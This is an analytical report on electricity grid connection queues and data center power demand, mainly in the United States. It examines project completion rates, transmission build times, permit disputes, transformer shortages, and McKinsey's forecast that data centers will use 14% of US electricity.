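In Spain, power plants and large consumers apply under the same national decree and request capacity at a particular node, usually a substation. Red Eléctrica calculates how much capacity remains at each node of the transmission grid, using limits on power flow, short circuits and stability similar to the American ones. The national regulator, the CNMC, sets the calculation method for both generators and consumers. Red Eléctrica generally handles requests in date order, though the government can reserve a node's capacity and award it through a competition.

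At a Spanish node with 250 MW left, A and B would receive 100 MW each, leaving only 50 MW for C. C's developer couldn't get the rest by paying for a major upgrade, because the government decides on those in a multi-year national plan and electricity customers pay for them through regulated charges. If A withdrew, nobody else's bill would change. Developers therefore know earlier how much capacity they will get and what it will cost, but a full node stays full until another project gives up its capacity or the grid expands.

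Spain also requires much more money at the start. A generator must put up a guarantee of €40 per kilowatt, or €8 million for the 200 MW solar farm, and can lose it by abandoning the project. Since the end of 2023, large consumers have had to put up a guarantee at the same rate, or €12 million for a 300 MW data center.

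## How much of the 2,500 GW would ever be built?

Developers will probably never build a large part of the 2,500 GW, even if there is room for it on the grid. The best records come from the United States. Of the generating and battery capacity that developers there asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%.

If the grid is all that blocks a project, its developer will build once a connection is available. The American records allow a rough test, because they show what developers did after signing an interconnection agreement. Rand and colleagues found that, of the capacity with agreements signed from 2000 to 2021, developers had withdrawn 43% by the end of 2024, while 42% was operating. The grid may still have caused some of these withdrawals, since a developer with a signed agreement may be waiting for a new line or facing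 a higher bill for upgrades. But so many withdrawals at this stage suggest that a connection offer often isn't enough.

### The American record

The latest edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up*, which the American Public Power Association summarized in July 2026, puts the US queue of power plants and storage at 2,061 GW at the end of 2025. That is 10% less than a year earlier and below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, counted 1,740 GW in June 2026. Counts differ because they cover different grid companies and dates. All these totals exceed the roughly 1,320 GW of power plants the country had at the end of 2024.

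The 13% completion rate could still rise to at most about 25%, because about 12% of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2020 was neither operating nor withdrawn. It is too early to know the final completion rate for newer requests, but Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, counted more than 1,800 GW of withdrawals among projects that entered the queues in 2020 or later.

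The previous edition of *Queued Up* gives results by technology for requests made from 2000 to 2019, as they stood at the end of 2024:

| Technology | Operating | Still active | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 17% | 2% | 82% |
| Wind | 15% | 6% | 79% |
| Solar | 9% | 17% | 72% |
| Solar with batteries | 9% | 38% | 51% |
| Batteries alone | 5% | 30% | 63% |

These are shares of capacity, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding and a few suspended projects. Gas has the highest completion rate of the five, but its lead over solar is partly because almost every gas project in the group had either opened or failed, while 17% of the solar capacity was still active. If developers completed most of that, solar would overtake gas. Batteries are even harder to judge because so many of their requests were still undecided.

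Large projects fail more often than small ones. Across all technologies, developers completed 19% of the requests in the same group but only 13% of the capacity. A total in gigawatts therefore gives the most weight to the projects that fail most often.

Many projects also withdraw late in the process. Among the 2024 withdrawals for which Rand and colleagues knew the stage, more than a third came during the facilities study or at the agreement stage. They knew the stage for only a third of withdrawn projects.

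Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* reports that in 2025 developers withdrew 733 GW from the queue, applied to add 481 GW and brought 50 GW into operation. Construction is speeding up, and PV Tech's *EIA* reports that the US Energy Information Administration expects a record 86 GW of new capacity in 2026. At that pace, the whole US queue would take 24 years to build, and 13% of it would take about three.

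Developers' opening dates are no better a guide. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* found that nearly 600 GW of queued projects were planned to deliver their first power in 2026, but only 95 GW of that was under construction.

### Why developers withdraw

Besides a grid connection, the developer of a power plant needs land, permits, equipment, a buyer for the electricity and a loan, and often has to secure most of these at the same time. A bank may refuse to lend until the developer has signed a buyer, while the buyer may want a firm price that the developer can't offer before knowing what the equipment will cost.

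PJM reported in 2025 that about 46 GW of projects in its territory had signed agreements but that many were held up by problems outside its control, such as getting federal, state and local permits. PJM has an interest in saying so, because politicians and developers blame it for slow connections. Berkeley Lab also lists permits and financing among the likely causes of withdrawals.

In July 2025 Congress sped up the end of federal tax credits for wind and solar power. A developer who had counted on a 30% credit for a $240 million solar farm would be left $72 million short without it. The developer can try to charge more for the electricity, but the buyer may then choose another supplier. S&P Global cites the law as one reason renewables and batteries are a shrinking share of the US queue. Stand-alone solar fell by 22% in a year, the steepest drop of any technology.

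Withdrawals were heaviest in the second half of 2025, after the law passed, which fits this explanation, though not perfectly. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* notes that very large groups of projects also reached decision points then in the queues of SPP and the Midwestern grid operator MISO. Developers there had to commit more money or leave, so some would have left even without the change in tax law.

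The gas capacity in the queue grew by 86% in 2025, to 253 GW, while solar, wind and storage all shrank. But only 18% of it has a draft or signed agreement, compared with about a third of solar and wind, so most of these new gas plants are at an early stage.

### How the queue lowers its own completion rate

The 75% of capacity that was withdrawn includes some good projects that failed because of the long queue. While a developer waits, an option to lease land can expire, interest rates can rise, a buyer can sign with someone else, and a tax credit can end. With a faster connection, a solar farm that lost its credit in 2025 might have opened in time to claim it. Its withdrawal would look like a financing problem, even though the delay caused it. Berkeley Lab's researchers warned in an earlier edition that the backlog could increase withdrawals and reduce completion rates, according to PV Tech's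 *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*.

A crowded grid also makes connecting to it more expensive. *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?*, by Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues, examines about 4,500 cost estimates from two decades of US applications. About 80% of applicants for the lower, as-available grade of service once owed nothing for upgrades to the wider network, but that share has fallen to 10%.

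Developers who can't know the cost of grid upgrades in advance have a reason to file more requests than they have projects. A developer planning one 200 MW plant may apply at three substations, wait for the study results and keep the cheapest site. This adds 600 MW to the queue. When the developer builds the plant and withdraws the other two requests, the completion rate for its requests is 33%, although it built everything it meant to build.

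The records don't distinguish such cases from real failures. Norris and colleagues note that developers sometimes split, merge or refile their requests, and that the data don't mark when this happens. Some of the withdrawn capacity may therefore be operating today under another request. The problem grew in 2024, when California's grid operator required a large group of applicants to resubmit their requests and the database counted those who didn't as withdrawn.

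Texas offers some evidence that connection rules matter. ERCOT doesn't make new plants wait for wider grid upgrades, and developers there completed 22% of the capacity they asked to connect from 2000 to 2019, the highest rate in the country. The rate was 9% in both California and the Southeast, even though utilities in the Southeast process requests faster than most regional operators do. Fast processing therefore doesn't guarantee construction, and Texas may lead partly because its market is easier to build in for other reasons.

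### Requests for data centers

Data centers have a much shorter record, and their requests have grown so fast that past results are of little use for predicting how many will be built. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the national total at more than 700 GW, about ten times what data centers now consume.

The comparison probably understates the gap. It implies a present demand of about 70 GW, more than other estimates. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* estimates that US data centers used 366 TWh in 2025, an average of 42 GW. At a load factor of 85%, their maximum demand would be about 49 GW, and the requests would be 14 times that. Even 366 TWh looks high beside the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for data centers worldwide. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from EPRI, a research institute that works for the power industry, puts data centers at only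 4 to 5% of US electricity use, which would make the ratio even larger.

If developers built all 700 GW and ran it at the same load factor, it would use about 5,200 TWh a year, compared with roughly 4,200 TWh for the whole United States today. No forecaster expects data centers to use more electricity than the entire country does now, so these requests can't all be for separate data centers that will open in the next few years.

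About two thirds of the total is in Texas. ERCOT's *Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025) put large-load requests at 239 GW in December 2025. By June 2026 they had nearly doubled to 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centers, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026).

An unofficial tracker, lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, compiles figures from ERCOT's slide presentations. It shows that in March 2026, 9.0 GW of large loads had approval to switch on and 3.9 GW were drawing power. The site describes this as a funnel in which 0.9% of requests become real. That is misleading, because no developer could have finished a data center requested a few months earlier. Calculating a fair completion rate would require following one year's requests until each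 project had opened or failed, as Berkeley Lab does for power plants.

Duplicate filings are an even bigger problem for data centers than for solar farms, because many data centers can operate in any of several states. Suppose a company needs one 300 MW site and asks four utilities for a connection. Each utility may not know about the other three requests, so adding up their lists gives 1,200 MW of demand instead of 300 MW. Some applicants also have no tenant. They own land near a power line and hope to sell it at a higher price once the site has a place in the queue.

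Utilities deal with this by giving more weight to requests that have passed more steps. Take an invented utility with 10 GW of requests. It might count 90% of the 1 GW under construction, 60% of the 2 GW with signed contracts and 5% of the 7 GW at an early stage:

0.9 GW + 1.2 GW + 0.35 GW = 2.45 GW

The utility may then reduce the result again, because data centers often draw less than the maximum they asked for. Utilities set the weights by judgment and have a reason to set them high. A US utility earns a regulated return on what it invests, so a larger forecast helps it justify more construction. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that this profit model is complicating attempts, including special tariffs for large loads, to weed out speculative projects.

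The IEA must have left out most early-stage requests for data centers, as it seems to have done for power plants. Large loads make up perhaps 200 GW of its worldwide total, far less than the requests in the United States alone. The IEA's count is older, but ERCOT alone already had 239 GW of requests in December 2025.

### The speculative part of the pipeline

Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm that sells energy data, has tried to separate the serious requests from the rest. *US utility large-load pipelines*, by its analyst Hertz-Shargel, describes a category of "high-confidence" load made up of sites that are under construction or have started connecting, projects whose developers have authorized construction and committed money to the utility, and projects that are in advanced talks and that the utility expects to go ahead.

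By early 2026 this category had reached 303 GW, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline*. Connelly, a colleague at the firm, reports in *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* that 195 GW has signed construction or supply agreements and another 107 GW is in advanced discussion. Those two figures add up to almost exactly the high-confidence total, so about a third of it seems to have no signed agreement.

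In August 2026, McKinsey reportedly concluded that utilities and grid operators would commit to only 28% of the 1,066 GW that data center developers had requested. The figure comes from a trade group's gleeful summary, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). It fits McKinsey's own publications, since 28% of 1,066 GW is 298 GW. The 1,066 GW total is much higher than the 700 GW reported in the press, probably because the two counts cover different utilities or include requests at different stages.

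The speculation is concentrated in Texas. Connelly classes 86% of the capacity in ERCOT utilities' pipelines as speculative or in early studies. In PJM's territory, more than a third is high-confidence. If the same 86% applied to Texas's 474 GW of requests, about 66 GW would remain, which is still more than all US data centers draw today, according to S&P Global.

Wood Mackenzie separately tracks data center projects that developers have made public. These totaled 331 GW in the first quarter of 2026, with 43%, or about 142 GW, under active development. Of the projects, 53% are past the permit stage, but they make up only 32% of the capacity, so larger projects tend to be less advanced, as with power plants. Newer companies, many of them planning very large speculative sites, account for 39% of the pipeline, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing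 Growth*.

Wood Mackenzie had put this list at 241 GW at the end of 2025, and Connelly reports 36 GW of additions in the following quarter. That makes 277 GW, not 331 GW. The firm seems to have revised its earlier figures, because it first reported 25 GW of additions for the last quarter of 2025, while Connelly's percentages imply about 44 GW. Part of the apparent boom in early 2026 therefore comes from better counting.

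Data centers with signed agreements may not be built either. Hertz-Shargel warns that new regulation, equipment shortages or rising prices can still stop a project that the utility has a legal duty to serve. There may also be too little electricity. *Breaking the speed limit* (Hertz-Shargel and Seiple, 2026) reports that utilities in PJM's territory had committed to 78 GW of large loads by April 2026, but that the power plants in development there could reliably supply only 36 GW. Unless developers propose many more plants, some of those customers will have to wait, bring their own power or give up.

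Data center projects already face obstacles besides grid constraints. Martucci (2026) lists shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as well as local opposition, in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. The insurer Allianz found in *Thinking fast, building slow* that half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. We can't tell from this figure how much capacity was cancelled, because it also includes delays.

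In 2025, when commitments were much smaller, Wood Mackenzie reported that utilities expected 60 GW of large loads to come online through 2030 and 93 GW by 2035. Those numbers are out of date, but they show how slowly even committed capacity turns into demand.

### From gigawatts to electricity

The IEA's count includes at least 1,700 GW of renewable projects. With every project built and a capacity factor of 25%, their yearly output would be:

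1,700 × 0.25 × 8.76 = about 3,720 TWh

That is nearly eight times the electricity the world's data centers used in 2025. The next table repeats the calculation with historical U.S. completion rates.

| Completion rate | Where the rate comes from | Capacity built | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Every project opens | 1,700 GW | 3,720 TWh |
| 57% | Signed US agreements, if all undecided projects open | 969 GW | 2,120 TWh |
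| 42% | Signed US agreements, counting only plants now open | 714 GW | 1,560 TWh |
| 13% | All US requests from 2000 to 2020 | 221 GW | 480 TWh |

None of these rates is a forecast for the IEA's projects. The 13% rate is almost certainly too low, because it includes requests that developers dropped within months, while the IEA counted only projects in advanced stages. The rates for signed agreements are a closer match, but an advanced-stage project may have passed some studies without having an agreement. Those rates also rely heavily on data from Texas and the Midwest.

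Other countries also have different rules. A Spanish developer who must put up €8 million for a 200 MW solar farm has less reason to file three requests for it than an American developer had in 2015. A country with strict entry rules could have a much higher completion rate without building any faster, because fewer weak projects enter its queue. The American completion rates also describe old projects, most of which applied before the recent reforms.

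The capacity factor is also uncertain. If it is 20% instead of 25%, every result in the table falls by a fifth. Solar farms in northern Europe have lower capacity factors than either figure, while good wind farms have considerably higher ones.

The batteries would add no electricity to the total. If developers built all 600 GW with two hours of storage, and every battery charged and discharged fully once a day, the batteries would deliver 438 TWh a year. But a typical battery returns only about 85% of the electricity it takes in, so charging them would take 515 TWh, 77 TWh more than they would deliver. They would still be useful because they can move solar power from midday to the evening, including some that the grid would otherwise waste.

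At a load factor of 85%, the 200 GW of large loads would use about 1,490 TWh a year. If developers built all the loads and batteries, they would have to complete about 42% of the renewables to cover what the rest of the queue consumed, and even then the power would not always be available when it was needed. If only 28% of the large loads opened, as Wood Mackenzie expects for American requests, they would use about 420 TWh a year, which 11% of the renewables could supply.

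## Why does the grid take longer to build than a data center?

Some developers in the queue are ready to build but need a line or substation that doesn't exist yet. A data center has one site and one owner, who can start work once local permits arrive. A long power line crosses land belonging to hundreds of owners, often in several states, and regulators have to agree on who pays for it. Utilities have recently finished short, simple lines in about two years, while longer ones have taken ten years or more. Most of the extra time goes to permits and legal disputes, and a shortage of large transformers now delays simple projects too.

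### The building times

Data centers take 1 to 3 years to build and solar and wind projects 1 to 5, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026*, while a new piece of the grid needs 5 to 15 years, including the time for planning and permits. The IEA gave the same range for grids in October 2023, so AI did not make grids slow. Allianz says developers can build a data center in under two years, but a grid connection in Northern Virginia can take up to seven, including the wait for studies.

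The IEA's ranges aren't fully comparable. The grid figure includes planning and permits, while the agency describes the others as times for "new builds", which may exclude finding a site and getting permits for it. The grid range is also wide because it covers everything from a single substation to a line across a country. The IEA estimates that a new high-voltage line takes seven years or more.

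Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to build a data center that needs such a line. The building could be ready in January 2029, but a line that takes seven years would open in 2034. To have the line ready by then, planners would have had to start in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out.

It isn't clear how much of the worldwide queue is waiting for new lines. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) says that slow permits, equipment shortages and poorly matched policies left almost 600 GW of late-stage renewable projects stuck in 2025. That is about a third of the 1,700 GW the agency counts as being in advanced stages. "Late-stage" seems to be a narrower category, so the other two thirds may also have grid problems, but the agency directly links only the 600 GW to these causes.

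### Planning after decades of flat demand

US electricity demand hardly grew for about 25 years. Utilities "got out of practice" at building in that time, Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies says in *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). Their planning methods date from the same period. According to *The power Grid Policy Toolkit*, an online guide to grid reform, planners in many countries still forecast demand from past trends and plan power plants, transmission and distribution separately.

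A grid planner can forecast demand from past growth when a town adds a few megawatts a year, but not when one customer asks for 300 MW at a single substation. The planner can't just add up the requests either, because developers will never build many of those data centers, and other customers would have to pay for the unused lines. The cautious choice is to wait for a signed contract. But then work on the line starts no earlier than work on the data center, and the customer has to wait the full time it takes to build the line.

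Texas avoided this delay with its Competitive Renewable Energy Zones, a program that planned lines to windy areas before most of the wind farms existed. *Fewer New Miles* (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) cites the program as a model of early planning. It reports nearly 4,000 miles of new high-voltage line in the United States in 2013, when Texas was finishing the program. FERC's Order 1920 now requires regional operators to plan large lines long in advance.

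Grid operators have started planning new power lines. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple list $11.8 billion of lines approved by PJM, $33 billion planned in Texas and $8.6 billion in SPP's territory. MISO has $10 billion of lines in progress and could add more than $20 billion. Texas aims to have its lines running by 2030 or 2031, but Hertz-Shargel and Seiple expect such projects to usually take 5 to 10 years. Many of the lines will therefore open after the data centers that utilities expect this decade.

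### Routes and permits

Permits are the main cause of delay for transmission projects, particularly in rich countries, according to the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). In the United States, a line between two states usually needs approval from both. If it crosses federal land, it also needs permits from the agencies that manage that land. One refusal can stop the whole project, because a line with a gap can't carry power from one end to the other. Opponents can also challenge each approval in court.

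Shreve and colleagues list seven high-voltage lines that US developers completed in 2024, along with the year the grid operator approved each one. Their table therefore shows the time from approval to completion but not the planning time before approval.

| Line | Location | Length | Approved | Time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal–Hickory Creek | Iowa and Wisconsin | 102 miles | 2011 | 13 years |
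| Ten West Link | California and Arizona | 125 miles | 2014 | 10 years |
| Roundup–Kummer Ridge | North Dakota | 33 miles | 2022 | About 2 years |
| Madison–Fayette | Ohio | 13 miles | 2022 | About 2 years |
| Three lines in Texas | Texas | 13 to 19 miles each | 2022 | About 2 years |

By the time MISO approved the Cardinal–Hickory Creek line, it had settled whether the line was needed and how to divide its cost. The long delay came afterwards, mostly from legal and permitting battles over the route through a wildlife refuge on the upper Mississippi. Ten West Link took ten years, even with help from a federal law that lets one agency coordinate environmental reviews. The Bureau of Land Management worked on that project with the National Park Service, the Department of Defense, tribal leaders and others.

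Each of the short lines stayed within one state and one utility's territory. AES Ohio built the Madison–Fayette line for a $4 billion battery factory and other new industry, which shows that a utility can serve a large new customer in about two years if the route is simple. In Texas, regulators speed up their review of lines that ERCOT calls critical.

The difference of 8 to 11 years between the two groups roughly indicates how much time state borders and federal land can add. Line length explains some of the difference, but probably not much, since crews can work on several stretches of a long line at once. The sample is also small and incomplete. Shreve and colleagues counted 322 miles of new high-voltage line in 2024, but FERC has since raised its figure to 888 miles, according to an addendum by Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), the pro-transmission group that supported their work.

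The correction also weakens one of Shreve and colleagues' arguments. FERC can approve the route of an interstate gas pipeline, but it has no comparable power over electric lines. They say this is why US companies built an average of 534 miles of large pipelines a year over five years, but only 345 miles of high-voltage line. Correcting the 2024 figure for lines from 322 miles to 888 raises their average to 458 miles, so the pipeline average is 17% higher rather than 55%.

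A one-year delay can also raise the cost of a large US grid project by up to 37%, according to a Grid Strategies study described in *1-year delay for large US grid projects can increase costs* (Hale, 2025). That figure is the top of the range, and Grid Strategies also wrote *Fewer New Miles* for a group that wants more transmission lines.

### Who pays for a shared line

Electricity spreads over every available path in a network, so a new line in one state can lower prices or prevent blackouts in another. Grid operators can't measure these benefits directly, so they estimate them with computer models and divide the line's cost accordingly. A state that distrusts the model has a reason to object.

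The largest recent dispute is about MISO's plan for the Midwest. MISO approved $21.8 billion of lines in 2024, including a network at 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage in use in the United States. The Niskanen Center's *2025 didn't close the transmission gap and 2026 won't either without change* reports that five state utility commissions filed a complaint in July 2025 to overturn the plan. A state might object because its customers could pay more for the lines than they save. For example, if MISO split the cost in proportion to electricity use, customers in a state that used 5% of the total would owe $1.09 billion. If the state's regulators expected the lines to save those customers only $600 million, they would oppose the plan even if it were a bargain for the region as a whole.

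The problem is worse for lines between regions because no single operator can divide the cost. FERC has required neighboring regions to coordinate since 2011, but Shreve and colleagues report that this process hasn't produced a single line. Such lines would often be the most valuable. The US Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) reports that average wholesale prices on the two sides of the Texas border differed by $31 to $48 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2023. At the lower figure, a 1 GW link in constant use would carry electricity worth about $270 million more a year at one end than at the other. The real gain would be smaller because the link would narrow the price difference. Texas has also kept its links few so that it stays largely outside federal regulation.

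Data centers have intensified these arguments. Arshad reports that Cornell University researchers estimated data centers in four US grids paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, leaving $5.13 billion for everyone else. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple warn of a political outcry if operators spread the cost of the planned regional lines over all customers, which could lead to new disputes over the rules before the lines are built.

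The time lost to these disputes varies greatly. The single-state lines in the table seem to have lost little, because it was simpler to settle who would pay within one state and one utility's territory, according to Shreve and colleagues.

### Transformers, cables and workers

Utilities have to order large transformers and cables years ahead. Manufacturers and buyers surveyed for the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* said that a large power transformer took up to four years to arrive and cables took two to three. The direct current cables used on some long routes took more than five years. Average waits for cables and large transformers had almost doubled since 2021.

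Waits in the United States look similar. A Wood Mackenzie survey reported by Power Magazine found average waits in mid-2025 of 128 weeks (two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. In September 2026, Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) put transformer waits at more than 160 weeks, and analysts at the consulting firm PwC gave a maximum of four years for the largest units, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). The shortage has probably not eased, though the figures come from different firms and may not cover the same equipment.

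The IEA found that power transformers cost about 75% more than in 2019, after adjusting for general inflation, and that cable prices had nearly doubled. Wood Mackenzie estimates a 77% increase for power transformers in the United States.

Transformer factories can't keep up with demand. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that US demand for power transformers has risen by 116% since 2019 and that supply falls 30% short. Megaproject, a construction news site, explains that new factories are slow to help because their machinery can take two to four years to arrive and engineers need training to work on custom designs. The special steel for transformer cores is also scarce. Manufacturers remember earlier booms that ended, and they have to judge whether orders will last long enough to pay for a new factory.

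A long wait for a transformer doesn't always delay a project. If a line needs seven years of permits and its transformer takes three years to arrive, the utility can order it in the fourth year and lose no time. But ordering before the permits are granted is risky, because the design may not suit another site if they are refused. Some utilities now reserve factory capacity for a whole program of projects instead of ordering for each one. On a simple two-year project, a three-year wait for the transformer adds at least a year. Data centers face the same problem, because their substations need transformers and switchgear (the equipment that cuts off a faulty circuit). A developer who doesn't order these early can end up with a finished building that can't be connected to the grid.

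Skilled workers are scarce as well. About 8 million people build, maintain and operate the world's grids, and the IEA expects the industry to need another 1.5 million by 2030. Training takes time, and utilities compete with data center builders for electricians and engineers.

### What utilities earn money on

US utilities generally earn their regulated return on equipment but not on running costs. In a hypothetical case, a line is overloaded for a few hours a year. The utility can build a second line for $100 million or install $5 million of sensors and controls that let the first line carry more power. If regulators allow a profit of 5% a year on the investment, the utility earns $5 million a year from the second line or $250,000 from the sensors and controls. The sensors and controls might solve the problem years sooner, but the utility has a financial reason to prefer the second line.

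The same rules favor lines inside a utility's own territory. If another company builds a long line between regions, the local utility earns nothing from it, and the line may bring in cheap power that competes with the utility's own plants. The Department of Energy found that utilities building within their own territory accounted for 98% of the circuit-miles that entered service from 2016 to 2024. (A mile of towers carrying two circuits counts as two circuit-miles.) About 40% of all the circuit-miles added in that period served mainly to keep the grid reliable.

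This pattern fits the incentive but doesn't prove that the incentive causes it. Much of the US grid is old and needs rebuilding whatever the profit rules are, and the permit and cost disputes described above would push a utility toward local work anyway.

### The shortfall in money and miles

The IEA said in February 2026 that the world's annual spending on grids had to rise by about 50% by 2030, from $400 billion to about $600 billion. *World Energy Investment 2026*, which the IEA published in May, put spending at nearly $450 billion in 2025 and about $550 billion in 2026. It also says that spending rose by $45 billion in 2025, so the $400 billion was the figure for 2024. By these figures, the world will have made three quarters of the needed increase between 2024 and 2026.

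The IEA acknowledges that part of the increase in spending only covers higher prices. If we assume that projects cost a fifth more than in 2024, $550 billion would buy only what $458 billion bought then, and the real increase would be less than a third of what the world needs. The target also rises with prices. Some regions will have high needs for a long time. *European Union Grid Investment Could Reach $120 Billion Annually* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the European Union could require $120 billion a year through 2040.

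US utilities have kept spending, but mostly on smaller lines and on replacing what they already had, so they haven't built many long lines. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple put construction of high-voltage transmission at an average of 560 miles a year since 2020, compared with more than 1,300 miles a year in the 2010s. The Department of Energy reports that US companies put between 8,700 and 12,500 circuit-miles into service each year from 2016 to 2023, but that count starts at 69 kilovolts and includes upgrades and rebuilt lines.

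Estimates of how much new high-capacity line the country needs each year are about nine times what it has recently been building. Shreve and colleagues put the need at roughly 5,000 miles a year. Allianz gives about 8,000 km, which is the same distance, so the two figures are probably one estimate in different units.

The 5,000 miles come from a 2024 Department of Energy study of the cheapest way to meet US demand through 2050. In its most modest case, the transmission system grows to 2.1 times its 2020 size. Shreve and colleagues start from an existing system of about 150,000 gigawatt-miles, a unit that multiplies the capacity of each line by its length. The calculation works out roughly like this:

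150,000 × 1.1 = 165,000 gigawatt-miles to add

165,000 ÷ 25 years = 6,600 gigawatt-miles a year

Building 5,000 miles a year would provide this if the average new line carried about 1.3 GW. Lines at 765 kilovolts can carry much more, so building many of them would reduce the miles needed. The estimate also describes the cheapest grid for 2050, not the minimum that data centers need by 2030. Even if the true need is half the estimate, the United States is building less than a quarter of what it needs.

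### What Howden's comparison measures

Since 2000, power to US data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year, while the capacity of the US grid has grown by an average of only 2%, according to Arshad's account of an analysis by the insurance broker Howden.

"Grid capacity" here very likely means the capacity of power plants, not transmission lines. US power plant capacity grew about 2% a year, from about 800 GW in 2000 to roughly 1,320 GW at the end of 2024. If the term does refer to power plants, the comparison doesn't measure how fast anyone builds transmission lines.

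The two percentages also have different bases. Howden says data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. If their use grows 19% in a year, they take up about another 1% of total capacity, while 2% growth in the whole grid adds twice as much. At these rates, data centers would start to need all of the added capacity in about 2030, when their share would reach 10.5%. The comparison is therefore a fair warning about the next decade, but it doesn't show that data centers have outpaced the grid by a factor of ten since 2000.

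The 19% is hard to believe as a steady rate. Over 25 years it would multiply demand by 77, which would mean data centers accounted for only 0.1% of US grid capacity in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. The 19% may be a simple average of yearly growth rates, which a few exceptional years can pull up. If demand doubles one year and stays flat the next, the simple average is 50%, but steady growth to the same level would be 41% a year.

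Howden also estimates that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid in 2030 to keep their share of the grid at 5%. That implies total data center demand of around 190 GW, more than twice McKinsey's forecast of 90 GW. Howden considers this outcome unlikely.

### China and Britain

China's state-owned State Grid Corporation started building the Changji–Guquan line in January 2016 and had it in operation by September 2019. The line runs for about 3,300 km, from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east, and can carry 12 GW. It is twenty times as long as Cardinal–Hickory Creek and took less than a third of the time, although the Chinese figure excludes the planning and approval before construction.

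State Grid plans, owns and operates the lines across most of China, and the central government approves the largest ones. Provinces can bargain over a route or the price of the power, but they are much less able to stop a line than American states are, and landowners are less likely than American ones to stop it in court. State Grid can also move quickly when its plans change. The IEA reports that the company brought forward projects scheduled for 2027 and 2028 and has approval to invest $100 billion in 2026, nearly a fifth of the world's grid spending that year. China also makes most of its own transformers, so its builders depend less on the factories that American and European utilities are competing for.

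Britain avoids the American disputes between states because one regulator, Ofgem, sets the rules on who pays for transmission throughout Great Britain. Ofgem has approved $13.6 billion to strengthen the network. Yet the IEA reports that industrial customers and electric car charging stations in the United Kingdom face connection delays, as they do in the Netherlands. Settling who pays isn't enough, because British lines still need planning permission and can face strong local opposition. British utilities also had as little reason as American ones to build ahead of demand, since the country's electricity use fell for most of the past two decades.

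Some of the time spent on permits is useful because it gives people along the route a chance to object, protects places such as the Mississippi refuge, and can keep customers from paying for a line they don't need. But even if a government granted every permit on the first day, a utility outside China would still wait two and a half to four years for a large transformer, unless it had ordered one in advance. Many data centers take less time than that to build, and the slowest take about as long.

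## How sound is the forecast that data centers will use 14% of US electricity?

McKinsey's forecast that data centers could use 14% of US electricity in 2030 is plausible, but two forecasts from June and July 2026 are lower, at about 12%. McKinsey's forecast dates from October 2025 and assumes the grid grows fast enough to supply the new data centers. Much of the gap may come from different assumptions about how much electricity everyone else will use. Utilities have to plan from such forecasts because a high-voltage line can take seven years or more to build.

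### Where the 14% comes from

The forecast comes from McKinsey's *Global Energy Perspective 2025* (2025), which says that data centers could account for more than 14% of US power demand by 2030 if current trends continue. A chart in the report gives 3% for 2022, 14% for 2030, and 28% for both 2040 and 2050. One press summary at the time mistakenly gave 14% as the figure for 2050, half of McKinsey's forecast for that year.

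The chart shows Continued Momentum, the middle of three scenarios. It assumes that the world economy grows by about 2.4% a year, carbon prices rise gradually, and technology costs keep falling at their past rate. McKinsey doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. It uses this one for most of its charts because the scenario lies between a slower and a faster pace of change, not because McKinsey considers it the most likely. The Spanish wording "will absorb" therefore presents one scenario as a prediction.

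The scenario also assumes that grid improvements will be approved and built fast enough to meet the added demand for electricity. The Iberian coverage paired the 14% with a warning that the grid can't keep up with AI, which conflicts with that assumption. If grid delays keep data centers waiting, their share in 2030 will be lower than if the lines were built on time, unless developers find power elsewhere.

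McKinsey's *AI's power binge* (September 2024) forecast that data centers would use 606 TWh in 2030, or 11.7% of US demand, according to McKinsey's description of the chart. A McKinsey chart from August 2025, reproduced by the law firm White & Case (2025), still shows 11.7%, but in October McKinsey's figure was 14%. The 2022 and 2030 numbers that Alves reports from the 2026 technology report match the October chart, so McKinsey almost certainly repeated the year-old forecast without updating it.

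Starting from 2022 also makes the remaining increase look larger than it is. In McKinsey's 2024 forecast, data centers reach 5.2% of US demand in 2025. From there, the share has to grow 2.7-fold to reach 14%, compared with 4.7-fold from 2022.

### Checking the 90 GW against the 14%

An earlier McKinsey forecast also suggests that the 90 GW covers all data centers, as the 14% does, and not only "AI infrastructure". Voronoi's *Data Centers Are Devouring U.S. Power* (2025) cites that forecast, in which demand from all US data centers rises from 25 GW in 2024 to more than 80 GW in 2030. The rise from 30 GW in 2025 to more than 90 GW looks like an update of it.

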